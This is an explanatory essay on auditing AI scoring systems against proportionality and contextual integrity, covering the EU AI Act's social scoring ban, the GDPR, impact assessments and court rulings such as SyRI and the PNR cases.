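# Proportionality and contextual integrity as auditable tests for AI scoring systems

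## What do the two tests ask of a score?

A scoring system is software that turns data about a person into a number, rank or label, which an organisation uses to decide how to treat that person. Banks score loan applicants, and public authorities score benefit claims to choose which ones to investigate. The social scoring ban in the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of scores, but most scores fall outside it and someone has to judge them case by case.

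People often use two tests to make that judgment. The proportionality test comes from law and requires that any limit on a right be justified by what the limit achieves. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of its social setting. Both tests developed as guides to human judgment, but an auditor needs requirements that an outsider can check against evidence. How far the tests can supply such requirements depends partly on what they apply to, so it helps to look first at how a score is produced.

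### From data to treatment

Developers start with records that an organisation has often collected for some other reason. They convert these records into features, which are the model's input variables. A year of bank transactions, for instance, might become the number of months in which the account was overdrawn. Developers usually also need past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on. The model is a formula that links the features to that outcome. It may be a short list of weighted points or a large neural network.

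*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes how developers usually build and test a model. They train it on one part of the data, assess it on a second and keep a third for a final evaluation, whose result they take as an unbiased estimate of real-world performance. They build the model mostly by induction from past cases, and the finished model then works like a fixed rule for interpreting new ones. Lending platforms infer creditworthiness this way, partly from unconventional variables, and employers use models to infer employability from the video interviews of millions of applicants a year.

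A score of this kind describes how people with similar features turned out in the past, but only as far as their outcomes were recorded. A model trained on past fraud investigations learns whom investigators caught, and its data include no known outcomes for people nobody investigated.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. Suppose an office scores 1,000 people from 0 to 100, and 50 score above 80 while 200 score above 60. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 quadruples the number of people under investigation without any change to the model. The office will probably catch more real cases but also wrongly flag more people (false positives). The last step is treatment, which can be as mild as a request for more documents or as severe as the loss of an income. A caseworker may read the file first, or the software may trigger the treatment automatically. The office can also share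 the score with another office, which may attach a different treatment to it.

Database matching in the 1980s was a simpler precursor to scoring. An agency could compare a list of welfare recipients with the US federal payroll and look for fraud among the people who appeared on both. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, recalls that the technique alarmed Congress enough that it passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988. Like a modern score, a match produces a new claim about a person from records that did not contain it, though a match is only a yes or no rather than a value on a scale.

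### Proportionality

A court turns to proportionality once someone has made a plausible case that a measure limits a right. For scores this hurdle can be low: under the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, automated analysis of stored data is in itself an interference with the rights of everyone whose personal data goes into it. The state must then justify the interference. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, set out the fully developed test in four steps:

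1. Legitimate aim: the judge confirms that the constitution allows the government to pursue this purpose.
2. Suitability: the judge verifies that the measure has a rational connection to the purpose.
3. Necessity: the judge checks that the measure curtails the right no more than the purpose requires. If a less restrictive measure would serve the purpose as well, the measure fails.
4. Balancing: the judge weighs the benefits of the measure against the cost to the right and decides which should prevail.

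A measure that fails one step is disproportionate, whatever its merits under the later ones.

The steps began in the Prussian law of police, a word that in the eighteenth century covered nearly everything the state did to intervene in society. Carl Gottlieb Svarez drafted the Prussian General Law of 1794, which directed the police to take the "necessary measures" for public peace, security and order. In lectures to the crown prince, he also described a form of balancing that favored freedom, in which the hardship the state averts must be much greater than the harm it does. These were principles for a ruler to adopt, and no court enforced them until Prussia's Higher Administrative Court, which began work in 1875.

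The court's best-known ruling, from 1882, depended on the aim of a police regulation. Berlin's police had restricted the height of buildings around a national monument on the Kreuzberg hill to protect the view, and had refused an owner permission for a four-storey house. Durner, in *Kreuzbergerkenntnis*, explains that the court struck the regulation down because the 1794 clause covered keeping order and averting danger, and "public order" did not include the whole of the common good. Durner also reports some doubts about the usual account of the ruling as the breakthrough of the rule of law in policing. The drafters of 1794 may not have intended the clause to grant power at all, and the court had decided almost the same dispute two years earlier.

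The court was applying the necessity requirement by 1886. Police had ordered a landowner to remove a post from the edge of his property because people might run into it, and the court held that lighting the post after dark was enough. In the same year, it ruled that police could not close a whole shop for distributing brandy without a licence, since the rest of the business was lawful.

Balancing took longer to settle. In 1929 a court in Jena considered the case of a hunter who had shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. The judges expressly refused to weigh interests. They held the shooting permissible solely because the hunter had no milder way to stop the man. That year a Hamburg court applied the same provision to a motorist who had forced another car to stop, and it did weigh the danger against the interest in catching a wrongdoer. As Stone Sweet and Mathews recount, the jurist Rupprecht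 Krauss argued in 1953 that a test of necessity alone can let a negligible public interest justify a severe infringement. The Federal Constitutional Court separated balancing from necessity in 1958, in a case about a Bavarian law on pharmacies, and in 1965 it declared, without citing any authority, that proportionality had constitutional status.

Peter Lerche, another jurist of the period, pointed out that officials can present almost any measure as necessary if they define its purpose broadly enough. The office that commissions a score will often also write its statement of purpose, so an auditor who accepts that statement without question has already conceded much of the office's case for necessity.

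EU law sets out its own version of the proportionality test in Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012). Any limit on a right must be provided for by law and respect the essence of that right. "Subject to the principle of proportionality", it must also be necessary and "genuinely meet" an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others. The EU Court of Justice turned this wording into a sequence of questions in a dispute over compulsory fingerprints on identity cards. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), a record of the ruling from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the court combined aim and suitability by asking whether the measure pursued a recognised objective and was actually appropriate for attaining it. It then examined whether other means, less harmful to the right, could reasonably achieve the objective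 just as effectively, and it left balancing until last. These three steps have the same content as the four that scholars count.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets out a fuller sequence of steps in its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019). The assessment starts with the quality of the law and the essence of the right, then turns to the objective and necessity, and reaches balancing only if the measure has passed every earlier step. In the guidelines, "proportionality" mostly refers to that last step alone, rather than to all four steps as in the broader usage.

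De Hert (2024) argues in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities* that the structured proportionality test is largely an academic construction, and that European courts like its language but give themselves leeway when they apply it. If de Hert is right, an auditor who follows the four steps faithfully can still reach a different answer from the court that later hears the case. The steps are still useful as a list of what needs evidence.

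### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity tests for a different problem, the inappropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum defines privacy as appropriate flow, whereas many accounts treat it as secrecy, so that every disclosure reduces it. Tenants give building owners details of their finances, and taxpayers report their earnings to the revenue service. By her definition, neither group loses any privacy, because these flows are appropriate to their settings.

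A flow of information is appropriate when it fits an informational norm, a rule that specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The norm covers people in their social roles, such as physician or teacher, and not merely as individuals. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may move. Consent is the familiar example, but information can also flow in confidence, by sale, because a law requires it or on condition of reciprocity. People in a street can see those who see them, and a video camera removes that reciprocity even though it films only what any passer-by could observe.

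To show the effect of a single parameter, take a physician who passes on a patient's diagnosis:

| Parameter | Appropriate flow | Wrongful flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the patient's physician | the patient's physician |
| Recipient | a specialist who treats the patient | a company where the patient has applied for a job |
| Subject | the patient | the patient |
| Information type | a diagnosis | a diagnosis |
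| Transmission principle | in confidence | in confidence |

The two columns differ only in the recipient, and the diagnosis is equally sensitive in both. A rule that sorted data into "sensitive" and "ordinary" would therefore miss the breach. In real scandals, more than one parameter usually goes wrong. When the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered about its users, it bypassed their consent, and the public also found the consultancy an unacceptable recipient.

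A description that leaves out a parameter is ambiguous, and people fill in the missing detail differently. Nissenbaum supports this with two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, that systematically varied descriptions of data practices and found that all five parameters affected people's responses. An analysis of US privacy rules for health and financial data found the same five in the legal texts. This is decent evidence that the parameters matter, though much of it comes from the theory's own author, and it does not show that the list is complete. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked on formal versions of the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter for how data is used. Nissenbaum has moved towards accepting it, mainly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it. The gap in the original five is clear for scores, because an office can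 use a score it already holds for a new purpose without sending it to anyone.

A breach in this sense is only a provisional finding, because new information flows can be beneficial. The theory has a further stage for judging whether the old norm should still apply.

### Where the tests part

Proportionality depends on a measure's aim and effects, while contextual integrity depends on whether a flow of information follows the norms of its setting. The same change to a scoring system can therefore matter a great deal under one test and hardly at all under the other. Suppose a tax office lowers its threshold and audits twice as many people. The burden on the public roughly doubles, which matters for proportionality, but an analyst mapping the data that feed the score would find the same flows as before. Now suppose the office instead copies its scores to a licensing authority, which files them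 and does nothing. Nobody's treatment changes, but the flow has a new recipient and needs an immediate check under contextual integrity. The new recipient also counts under proportionality, since the EU Court of Justice considers how many people have access when it assesses the seriousness of an interference, but access is one factor among several.

The tests also use different standards of comparison. To assess necessity, a judge compares the measure with other ways to reach the same aim. An analyst of contextual integrity compares the information flow with established practice in the setting, which initially favors an old, harmful practice over a new, useful one.

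The two tests also differ in principle. Proportionality assumes a conflict in which a right has been restricted and a public gain must make up for the restriction. Nissenbaum objects to setting privacy against security or efficiency in this way, because an information flow that serves security may be entirely appropriate, in which case nobody has given up any privacy. On this view, a lawyer who goes straight to balancing skips the prior question of whether the flow was wrong. A defender of proportionality can reply that settled norms may be oppressive, and that a person harmed by a flow is owed a justification even when everyone regards it as normal.

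In practice the two tests overlap. The EDPS describes proportionality analysis as "always contextual" and asks early on who the data will be shared with and for what purpose. In the later stage of contextual integrity, the auditor considers who gains and who loses. An auditor who runs both tests will collect some of the same evidence twice and should not count it as two independent findings.

### Auditable constraints

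Neither test, as it stands, gives an auditor a document to open or a figure to compare. An auditable constraint does. It is a requirement that comes with the evidence needed to check it, a pass mark and a named decision-maker, so that an outsider can verify the result. The check has three possible results:

- Met: the evidence is sufficient and reaches the pass mark.
- Not met: the evidence is sufficient and shows that the system falls short.
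- Undetermined: the evidence is missing or too thin to settle the matter, or the decision-maker has not yet made a judgment on which the result depends.

For example, a bank may require that only its lending department see its credit scores. The evidence is the access log for the past twelve months, the pass mark is zero views from outside the department, and the bank's data protection officer decides which staff count as part of the department. The requirement is met if a complete and reliable log shows no outside views, and not met if the log shows two views by the marketing team. If the log covers only seven months and shows no outside views, the result is undetermined. A single outside view in those seven months would still make the result "not met", because a partial record can prove a breach even where it cannot prove compliance.

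The EDPS guidelines end in a two-way decision, "go" or "no go", but they leave room for something like the undetermined result. Under the guidelines, the proportionality test for a new measure does not count as properly performed if nobody has assessed how well existing measures work. They also require proof that a measure is necessary before it goes forward, so missing evidence counts against the proposer. An auditor should keep this rule about the burden of proof separate from the finding. "Undetermined" describes the state of the evidence, and whoever has authority over the score decides whether it may run in the meantime.

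The named decision-maker matters most where a requirement contains a word such as "justified" or "appropriate". An auditor can confirm that a city council voted to accept a certain number of wrongful investigations and check whether the system stays below that number, but can't show from this that the council chose well.

### The city case

The example for both tests is a fictional city that scores 10,000 benefit recipients for fraud risk. A model combines each recipient's benefit file, income from tax records, household water use and missed appointments into one score. The city investigates recipients who score above a threshold it has set. To know how many of them it flags wrongly, the city would have to measure the error rates. It also passes the scores to its housing office.

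## Which laws already apply both tests to scores?

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which bans social scoring, contains a rough version of each test. One part of the ban depends on where the data came from, much as contextual integrity does, and another on whether the resulting treatment is disproportionate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has similar requirements spread over several articles. Auditors in the EU have to apply the wording of these laws, which differs from the theory in ways that can change an audit's result.

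### The elements of the ban

The ban covers anyone who puts a certain kind of AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The system must evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", on the basis of their social behaviour or of personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. The score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, and that treatment must meet at least one of two conditions:

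- Context limb: the treatment takes place in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected".
- Proportionality limb: the treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each element of the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

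The Commission considers most elements of the ban easy to meet. It counts paying debts and obeying traffic rules as social behaviour, and income, address and type of car as personal characteristics. It reads the time requirement as excluding a one-off rating from a single narrow setting, but warns against using that requirement to get around the ban.

"Unfavourable" treatment requires only that a person fares worse than others, and the Commission gives the example of extra inspections of people suspected of fraud. The fictional city's investigations would therefore count, even when they find nothing. The ban can still apply when a caseworker reviews the case, if the AI output plays a "sufficiently important role" in the decision. It can also apply whether the city built or bought the score, and before any harm has happened, as long as the system is capable of causing it.

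The requirement that the system be AI may exclude more scores. Genicot points out in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that many scores do not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. If a clerk used a spreadsheet and a short list of weighted points to select the same people for investigation as a neural network does, the ban might not apply.

### How the limbs differ from the tests

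The context limb of the ban shares with contextual integrity the idea that information belongs to a setting, but it omits most of the theory. It compares two contexts without considering the sender or the transmission principle, so a person's consent does not make a banned use lawful. It applies only when someone is treated badly, so a flow of information can breach an informational norm without coming under the ban. It also leaves out the later stage of Nissenbaum's theory, in which the benefits of a new flow can justify departing from the old norm.

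The proportionality limb departs further from its model. It compares the treatment with what the person did rather than with the gain for a public aim, which is closer to the criminal-law rule that a punishment should fit the offence. Suppose the city stops benefits for a year for anyone who misses two appointments. In a constitutional case, it could argue that the measure saves a great deal of money. Under the limb's wording, the savings are irrelevant because they don't make missing two appointments any more serious. The limb also lacks a necessity step, so nobody has to look for a milder measure.

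The Commission's guidelines partly remove this difference. With the general principle of proportionality in mind, the Commission compares the severity of the treatment with the gravity of the behaviour to decide whether the treatment is disproportionate "for the legitimate aim pursued". It adds that treatment may be "unjustified" if it has no legitimate aim. It leaves open whether a very valuable aim could excuse harsh treatment of a trivial act. If it could, the limb would give less protection than its wording suggests.

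Treatment is also hard to compare with behaviour when a score uses little behaviour. Genicot observes that people can be held responsible for their behaviour, unlike their age or the result of an IQ test. If a model flags a woman because of her age and address, she has done nothing whose gravity anyone could assess. This could mean that any detriment to her is excessive, or that this limb does not fit her case. The word "unjustified" supports the first reading, but the text does not settle the question. The same difficulty arises with every false positive, since a person whom the city wrongly suspects of fraud has committed none.

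### From "trustworthiness" to almost any score

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, already contained both limbs of the ban, but it was narrower, covering only public authorities and those acting for them, and only scores of people's "trustworthiness". The drafters had in mind China, which had announced a Social Credit System in 2014 to rate citizens' conduct. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, named China when he defended the ban in 2023. China has never run the national score for every citizen that Europeans feared, and its local scoring schemes are mostly voluntary experiments that offer rewards such as cheaper bus fares. Chinese courts do keep a blacklist of people who evade judgments, with severe consequences such as a bar on air travel.

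In 2019, an expert group set up by the Commission distinguished scores confined to one domain from "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of someone's moral personality across all areas of life. This distinction also influenced the draft, whose explanatory text described social scoring as something done "for general purpose".

These limits disappeared during the negotiations. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in 2021 that the ban also cover companies, and the Council and the Parliament took up the idea in 2022 and 2023. The final text of 2024 does not mention public authorities, trustworthiness or a general purpose. Recital 31, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the ban should not affect lawful evaluations "carried out for a specific purpose".

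The word "trustworthiness" was vague, but it limited the ban to judgments of character. Without it, the definition covers an ordinary credit score, which evaluates people by their income and payment history. Whether a score is banned now depends almost entirely on the two limbs.

### What the Commission would prohibit

The Commission illustrates the limbs with examples, many of them close to systems that European authorities have used. Under the context limb, a tax office may not use taxpayers' social habits or internet connections to select returns for inspection. A welfare agency may not estimate fraud from behaviour on social platforms, performance at work or a spouse's nationality, but it may use lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit. A labour office that scores unemployed people for support may consider age and education but not marital status or chronic illness.

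Examples under the proportionality limb include an agency that scores families to find children at risk and removes children after minor lapses, such as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine, and a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents whose trustworthiness scores are low because of late library books, rubbish put out on the wrong day and too little volunteering. Other examples fall under both limbs, including a tax authority that profiles childcare benefit recipients by low income and dual nationality and then reclaims money on terms that ruin families, as happened in the Netherlands.

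Companies can breach the ban too. The Commission gives the example of an insurer that obtains spending data from a bank and uses it to set life insurance premiums, although the data is irrelevant to eligibility for the insurance.

The permitted examples include credit scores built from income, expenses and debts in line with consumer law. An insurer may raise a driver's premium after a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. An online shop may offer faster returns to customers who rarely return goods, because other customers still get the standard process. Police may combine data on people's behaviour in several contexts if the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the treatment is proportionate under criminal and police law.

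The police example shows how far the guidelines have moved from contextual integrity. The Act refers to related *contexts*, but the Commission often considers whether data are *relevant* to the score's purpose. A patient's confession to a psychiatrist may be highly relevant to a police inquiry, yet passing it on could still breach the norms of medicine. Relevance is a weaker safeguard, and developers can usually supply some evidence of it by showing that a variable improves the model's predictions. The Commission does not appear to accept such evidence as enough. It rejects internet connections as a sign of tax or benefit fraud because they have no "apparent connection" to it, without considering whether they predict it.

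Legislators can remove much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which data a score may use. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use information from social networks or special categories of data, such as data about health or religion. An auditor can check a lender's list of variables against these prohibitions and identify a clear breach without needing a theory of social contexts. Most public scoring has no such rules, so an auditor needs someone with authority to decide what counts as related.

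The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). When a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, checks a score, both must show that the practice is legitimate. They must disclose the types and sources of data, and show that they process only data from the related context, that the system performs as intended, and that any bad treatment is proportionate. The requirements on data disclosure and context are close to auditable constraints, but there is still no threshold for judging whether treatment is proportionate.

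### Is the ban broad and useful, or only vague?

Genicot argues that the breadth of the ban is its strength. On this reading, nearly every AI score of an individual meets the opening definition, and a score becomes "social" through its use. A credit score may be lawful when a bank uses it for a loan but prohibited when a landlord uses it to choose tenants, whatever its makers intended. Landlords, employers and car insurers in North America and Britain have used credit scores this way. Genicot also sees a possible breach when a lender uses a score only for credit decisions but bases it on data far removed from lending, such as an applicant's social network activity.

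The Act and the guidelines differ on the reuse of a finished score. The Act compares the context of the treatment with the context of the original data, so the landlord's use clearly falls within the context limb. Under the Commission's guidelines, the data must also come from contexts unrelated to the one "in which the scoring takes place". A credit bureau that scores people on credit data is using data from a related context, so a landlord could argue that the ban doesn't cover the later use of the score. The argument is weak because the Act's text prevails over guidelines, but the city's housing office could make the same argument about the fraud scores it receives.

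Some of Genicot's agreement with the Commission is not independent support. Genicot discloses sharing a draft of the article with the Commission's team in August 2024, and the guidelines reproduce some of the article's statements. They agree, for example, that a score can lead to bad treatment by an organisation other than the one that made it.

A serious objection to the hopeful reading is that relatedness is a matter of degree. Data from a person's social network can help predict whether that person will repay a loan, so the data are statistically related to credit. People who object to their use mean that lenders ought not to use them, and the word "unrelated" gives no standard for deciding that. Proportionality adds little certainty because it also depends on the circumstances, and the Commission calls for a "case-by-case" assessment under both limbs. The exemption for lawful practices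 is nearly circular, because an organisation consults the ban to learn whether its practice is lawful.

Rewards make the boundary even harder to draw. If a housing office moves people with good scores up the waiting list, everyone else waits longer. The Commission accepts that preferential treatment of some people can be unfavourable treatment of others, and it mentions priority for housing. But it permits the online shop's privileges for good customers. The difference is presumably how much the others lose, which is again a question of degree.

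Both readings rest on the same broad text, and which is more convincing depends on who is using it. A claimant's lawyer can make broad use of a flexible prohibition that has no exceptions, but an auditor who must say beforehand whether a system complies gets clear answers only in extreme cases. Scoring benefit claimants by their spouse's ethnic origin fails, and checking their declared income against tax records for the same benefit probably passes. The city's use of water data falls between these two cases. Very low use may suggest that nobody lives at the claimed address, but residents supplied the data to get water. The result of that check is undetermined until someone with authority decides whether water supply and benefits are related contexts.

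### The GDPR's version of the tests

The GDPR applies to any score that involves personal data, whether or not it uses AI. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, draws a clear link between this rule and the context limb. Purpose limitation applies earlier, however, because an organisation can breach it even if no one is treated badly.

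Article 6(4) says how to judge compatibility. In the regulation as adopted in 2016, an organisation must take into account, among other things:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, in particular its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, in particular whether they are sensitive or concern criminal offences;
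4. the possible consequences for those people;
5. the safeguards in place, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

This list combines the two tests more thoroughly than the AI Act does. The link, the context and the nature of the data correspond roughly to parameters of an informational norm, while consequences and safeguards belong to proportionality. For the city's water data, the link to benefit fraud is weak, and residents can hardly avoid dealing with the water supplier. The possible consequences include an investigation and the loss of an income. These three factors count against the city, but Article 6(4) does not assign them weights. An auditor can verify that the city considered each factor and recorded its evidence. The city must still judge whether the purposes are compatible, and a data protection authority or court can overturn that judgment.

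The city may not need a compatibility assessment, because Article 6(4) does not require one if the people concerned consent, or if the new use rests on a law that is a "necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" to protect certain public objectives. A public body will often rely on such a law, and the dispute is then about whether the law is proportionate rather than about the flow of data.

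Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The rule descends from a 1978 French restriction on automated decisions, which was partly a response to criticism of GAMIN, a system the French health ministry designed in 1970. GAMIN used medical certificates and facts such as parents' occupations to identify children at risk, and it drew criticism because it labelled children from poor families more often. The EU Court of Justice has since held, in its SCHUFA ruling, that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

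Article 22 and the ban overlap only in part. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, subject to safeguards, whereas the ban has no exceptions. But Article 22 can apply even when a score uses relevant data and leads to a fair outcome, because it concerns the absence of a human decision. An organisation can avoid it by giving an official a meaningful role in the decision, even if the data remain inappropriate and the treatment harsh.

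### Duties to assess the impact

The GDPR also requires some organisations to apply a proportionality test themselves and write it down. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Such processing expressly includes systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks and set out measures against them. An auditor can readily check whether the assessment exists, predates the system and covers these points. The GDPR does not oblige the organisation to publish it, so an outsider may need a regulator's help to see it.

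Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe the process the system will serve, how long and how often they will use it, and which groups it is likely to affect. They must also identify specific risks of harm, explain how people will oversee the system, and plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

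Despite its name, this assessment contains less of the constitutional test than Article 35 does, because its list of contents doesn't expressly require a judgment of necessity or proportionality. A city could describe every harm in detail and never compare the score with a milder alternative. The two assessments therefore complement each other. A 2026 amendment lets an organisation refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where that already meets an Article 27 obligation. It also requires the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to produce a template.

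### What applies in December 2026

The amendment is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the social scoring ban unchanged and, from 2 December 2026, banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Its main effect on scores was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Annex III of the AI Act lists these systems, including AI that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The city's fraud score probably falls under Annex III too, because it informs decisions to reduce or reclaim benefits.

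| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| GDPR, including Articles 5, 6, 22 and 35 | 25 May 2018 |
| Social scoring ban | 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties and supervision for the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The legislators said they needed the delay because technical standards were lacking, as were national authorities ready to enforce the rules. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026.

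If the city's score is in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the city has until August 2030 to comply with Article 27. A bank's credit score in the same position could stay outside the high-risk duties indefinitely, because the 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. The ban makes no exception for older systems. For now, the city must be able to produce the assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, not the one under Article 27. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate omnibus in November 2025, so an auditor should check the wording in force at the time of the audit.

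Checking whether a score wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The European Union also widened permission to process such data. A new Article 4a allows organisations that use scores, as well as those that build them, to do so where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require them to look for bias in scores outside the high-risk category. One of its conditions bars other parties from accessing the data, so an outside auditor may have to rely on figures the organisation has calculated itself.

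Nobody appears to have enforced the social scoring ban yet. In early 2026, FPF knew of no announced action. In September 2026, Denmark's AI supervisor, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reported its first completed inspections on prohibited AI practices in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), but that category covers every ban in Article 5, not only social scoring. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, a guide for compliance officers. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities, so the city might face a much smaller fine than a bank, or none. With no ruling to follow, the city's lawyers have only the Commission's examples to help them decide which data are unrelated to benefit fraud, and none of those examples concerns water use.

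## What have courts checked when the state profiles people?

No court appears to have ruled on the social scoring ban, but judges have applied proportionality to automated state profiling for years, in cases about benefit fraud, air travel, phone data and tax. In most of these cases the state lost or had to accept tight limits, usually because a safeguard or evidence was missing, and only occasionally because the court found that the profiling did too much harm for what it achieved.

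### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, a risk indication system) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and some other public bodies could form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including fines, taxes, property and housing.

The software compared the linked, pseudonymised files with a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, more for rarer ones, and a total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then looked at the decrypted files behind the hits and removed errors. Anyone still flagged became the subject of a "risk report". The ministry could keep the report for two years and pass it to police or prosecutors on request, and nobody had to tell the person.

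The Waterproof project, a forerunner of SyRI that began in 2005, closely resembled the fictional city's score. It used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The Dutch data protection authority criticised it.

Several civil society groups and a trade union federation took the state to court over SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) applied Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and allows only limits that are "necessary in a democratic society". The parties agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court found a pressing social need, relying on uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud.

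The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results. The court replied that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to establish a system's effectiveness beforehand. The claimants also proposed a milder alternative, stricter checks when people first apply for benefits, but the court held that they had supplied too few facts to show that these checks would meet the need. SyRI therefore passed the early steps with almost no evidence of how well it worked. An auditor following the EDPS guidelines would have been stricter and expected the proposer to prove necessity.

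The court found that the SyRI law did not strike a fair balance. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their conduct, so the court could not verify whether SyRI was a simple decision tree, as the state maintained, or something closer to deep learning. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, the court assumed that no deep learning was in use at the time. It was less willing to trust the state on accuracy. The state said that inspectors had validated the model, but neither the legislation nor the state's evidence showed how.

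The court could not rule out discrimination either. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges did not consider this unlawful in itself, but they saw a risk that the model would make links based on low income or an immigrant background. They could not check whether anything prevented that. The analysts' review of the hits was insufficient because the method of final selection was also secret.

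The second ground was inadequate oversight. Each agency decided for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent body reviewed the full combination of data in advance. A national steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out one data protection impact assessment, before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it had not done one for each project when there had been only five.

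The court did not determine whether SyRI was inaccurate or biased. The state lost because it had not justified the interference, as it was required to. The court also declined to order the state to disclose the models, and it accepted that "further legal safeguards" might make up for secrecy, without listing them. A confidential inspection by an independent body might therefore have been enough. The court set aside only the provisions specific to SyRI, so the agencies kept their general power to exchange data. The government did not appeal.

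### Air passengers

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with details such as the itinerary, contact information and means of payment. In 2015, the European Parliament asked the EU Court of Justice about a draft agreement to send these records to Canada, which would screen them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In Opinion 1/15, delivered in July 2017, the court accepted the transfer's aim and suitability but found that several terms went beyond what was strictly necessary, so the EU could not conclude the agreement in that form. One term would have let Canada keep data on all passengers after they had left the country, even those who had given no cause for concern.

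The court also set conditions for the screening itself. Automated analysis of unverified data has some margin of error, so:

- the models and criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory;
- the databases used for comparison must be reliable, up to date and relevant to terrorism or serious transnational crime;
- a person must re-examine every positive result before the authorities take any measure against the passenger.

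These conditions return in the later rulings, sometimes almost word for word.

By 2022 the court had figures on how such screening performed. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing the EU's own PNR Directive, under which a passenger information unit in each member state compares bookings with databases and pre-determined risk criteria. At least five out of six people flagged by this processing in 2018 and 2019 proved to be wrong matches when staff reviewed them individually, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022).

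The court still found the system suitable because automated processing had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It reasoned that errors reduced the system's suitability but did not eliminate it. Suitability depended mainly on the staff who checked the matches. An auditor can't tell from the figure how many dangerous passengers the software missed or how likely an innocent traveller was to be selected, because the figure is only the share of matches that were wrong.

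At the necessity stage, the court upheld the directive by reading it very restrictively. One commentary on the ruling is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The directive had allowed comparison with "relevant" databases, and the court limited these to databases of persons or objects that are sought or under alert. The authorities must use those databases to fight terrorism and serious crime that has at least an indirect link with air travel. An auditor can check this condition with a list. A unit that compares bookings with social media profiles breaks it, even if the profiles are useful.

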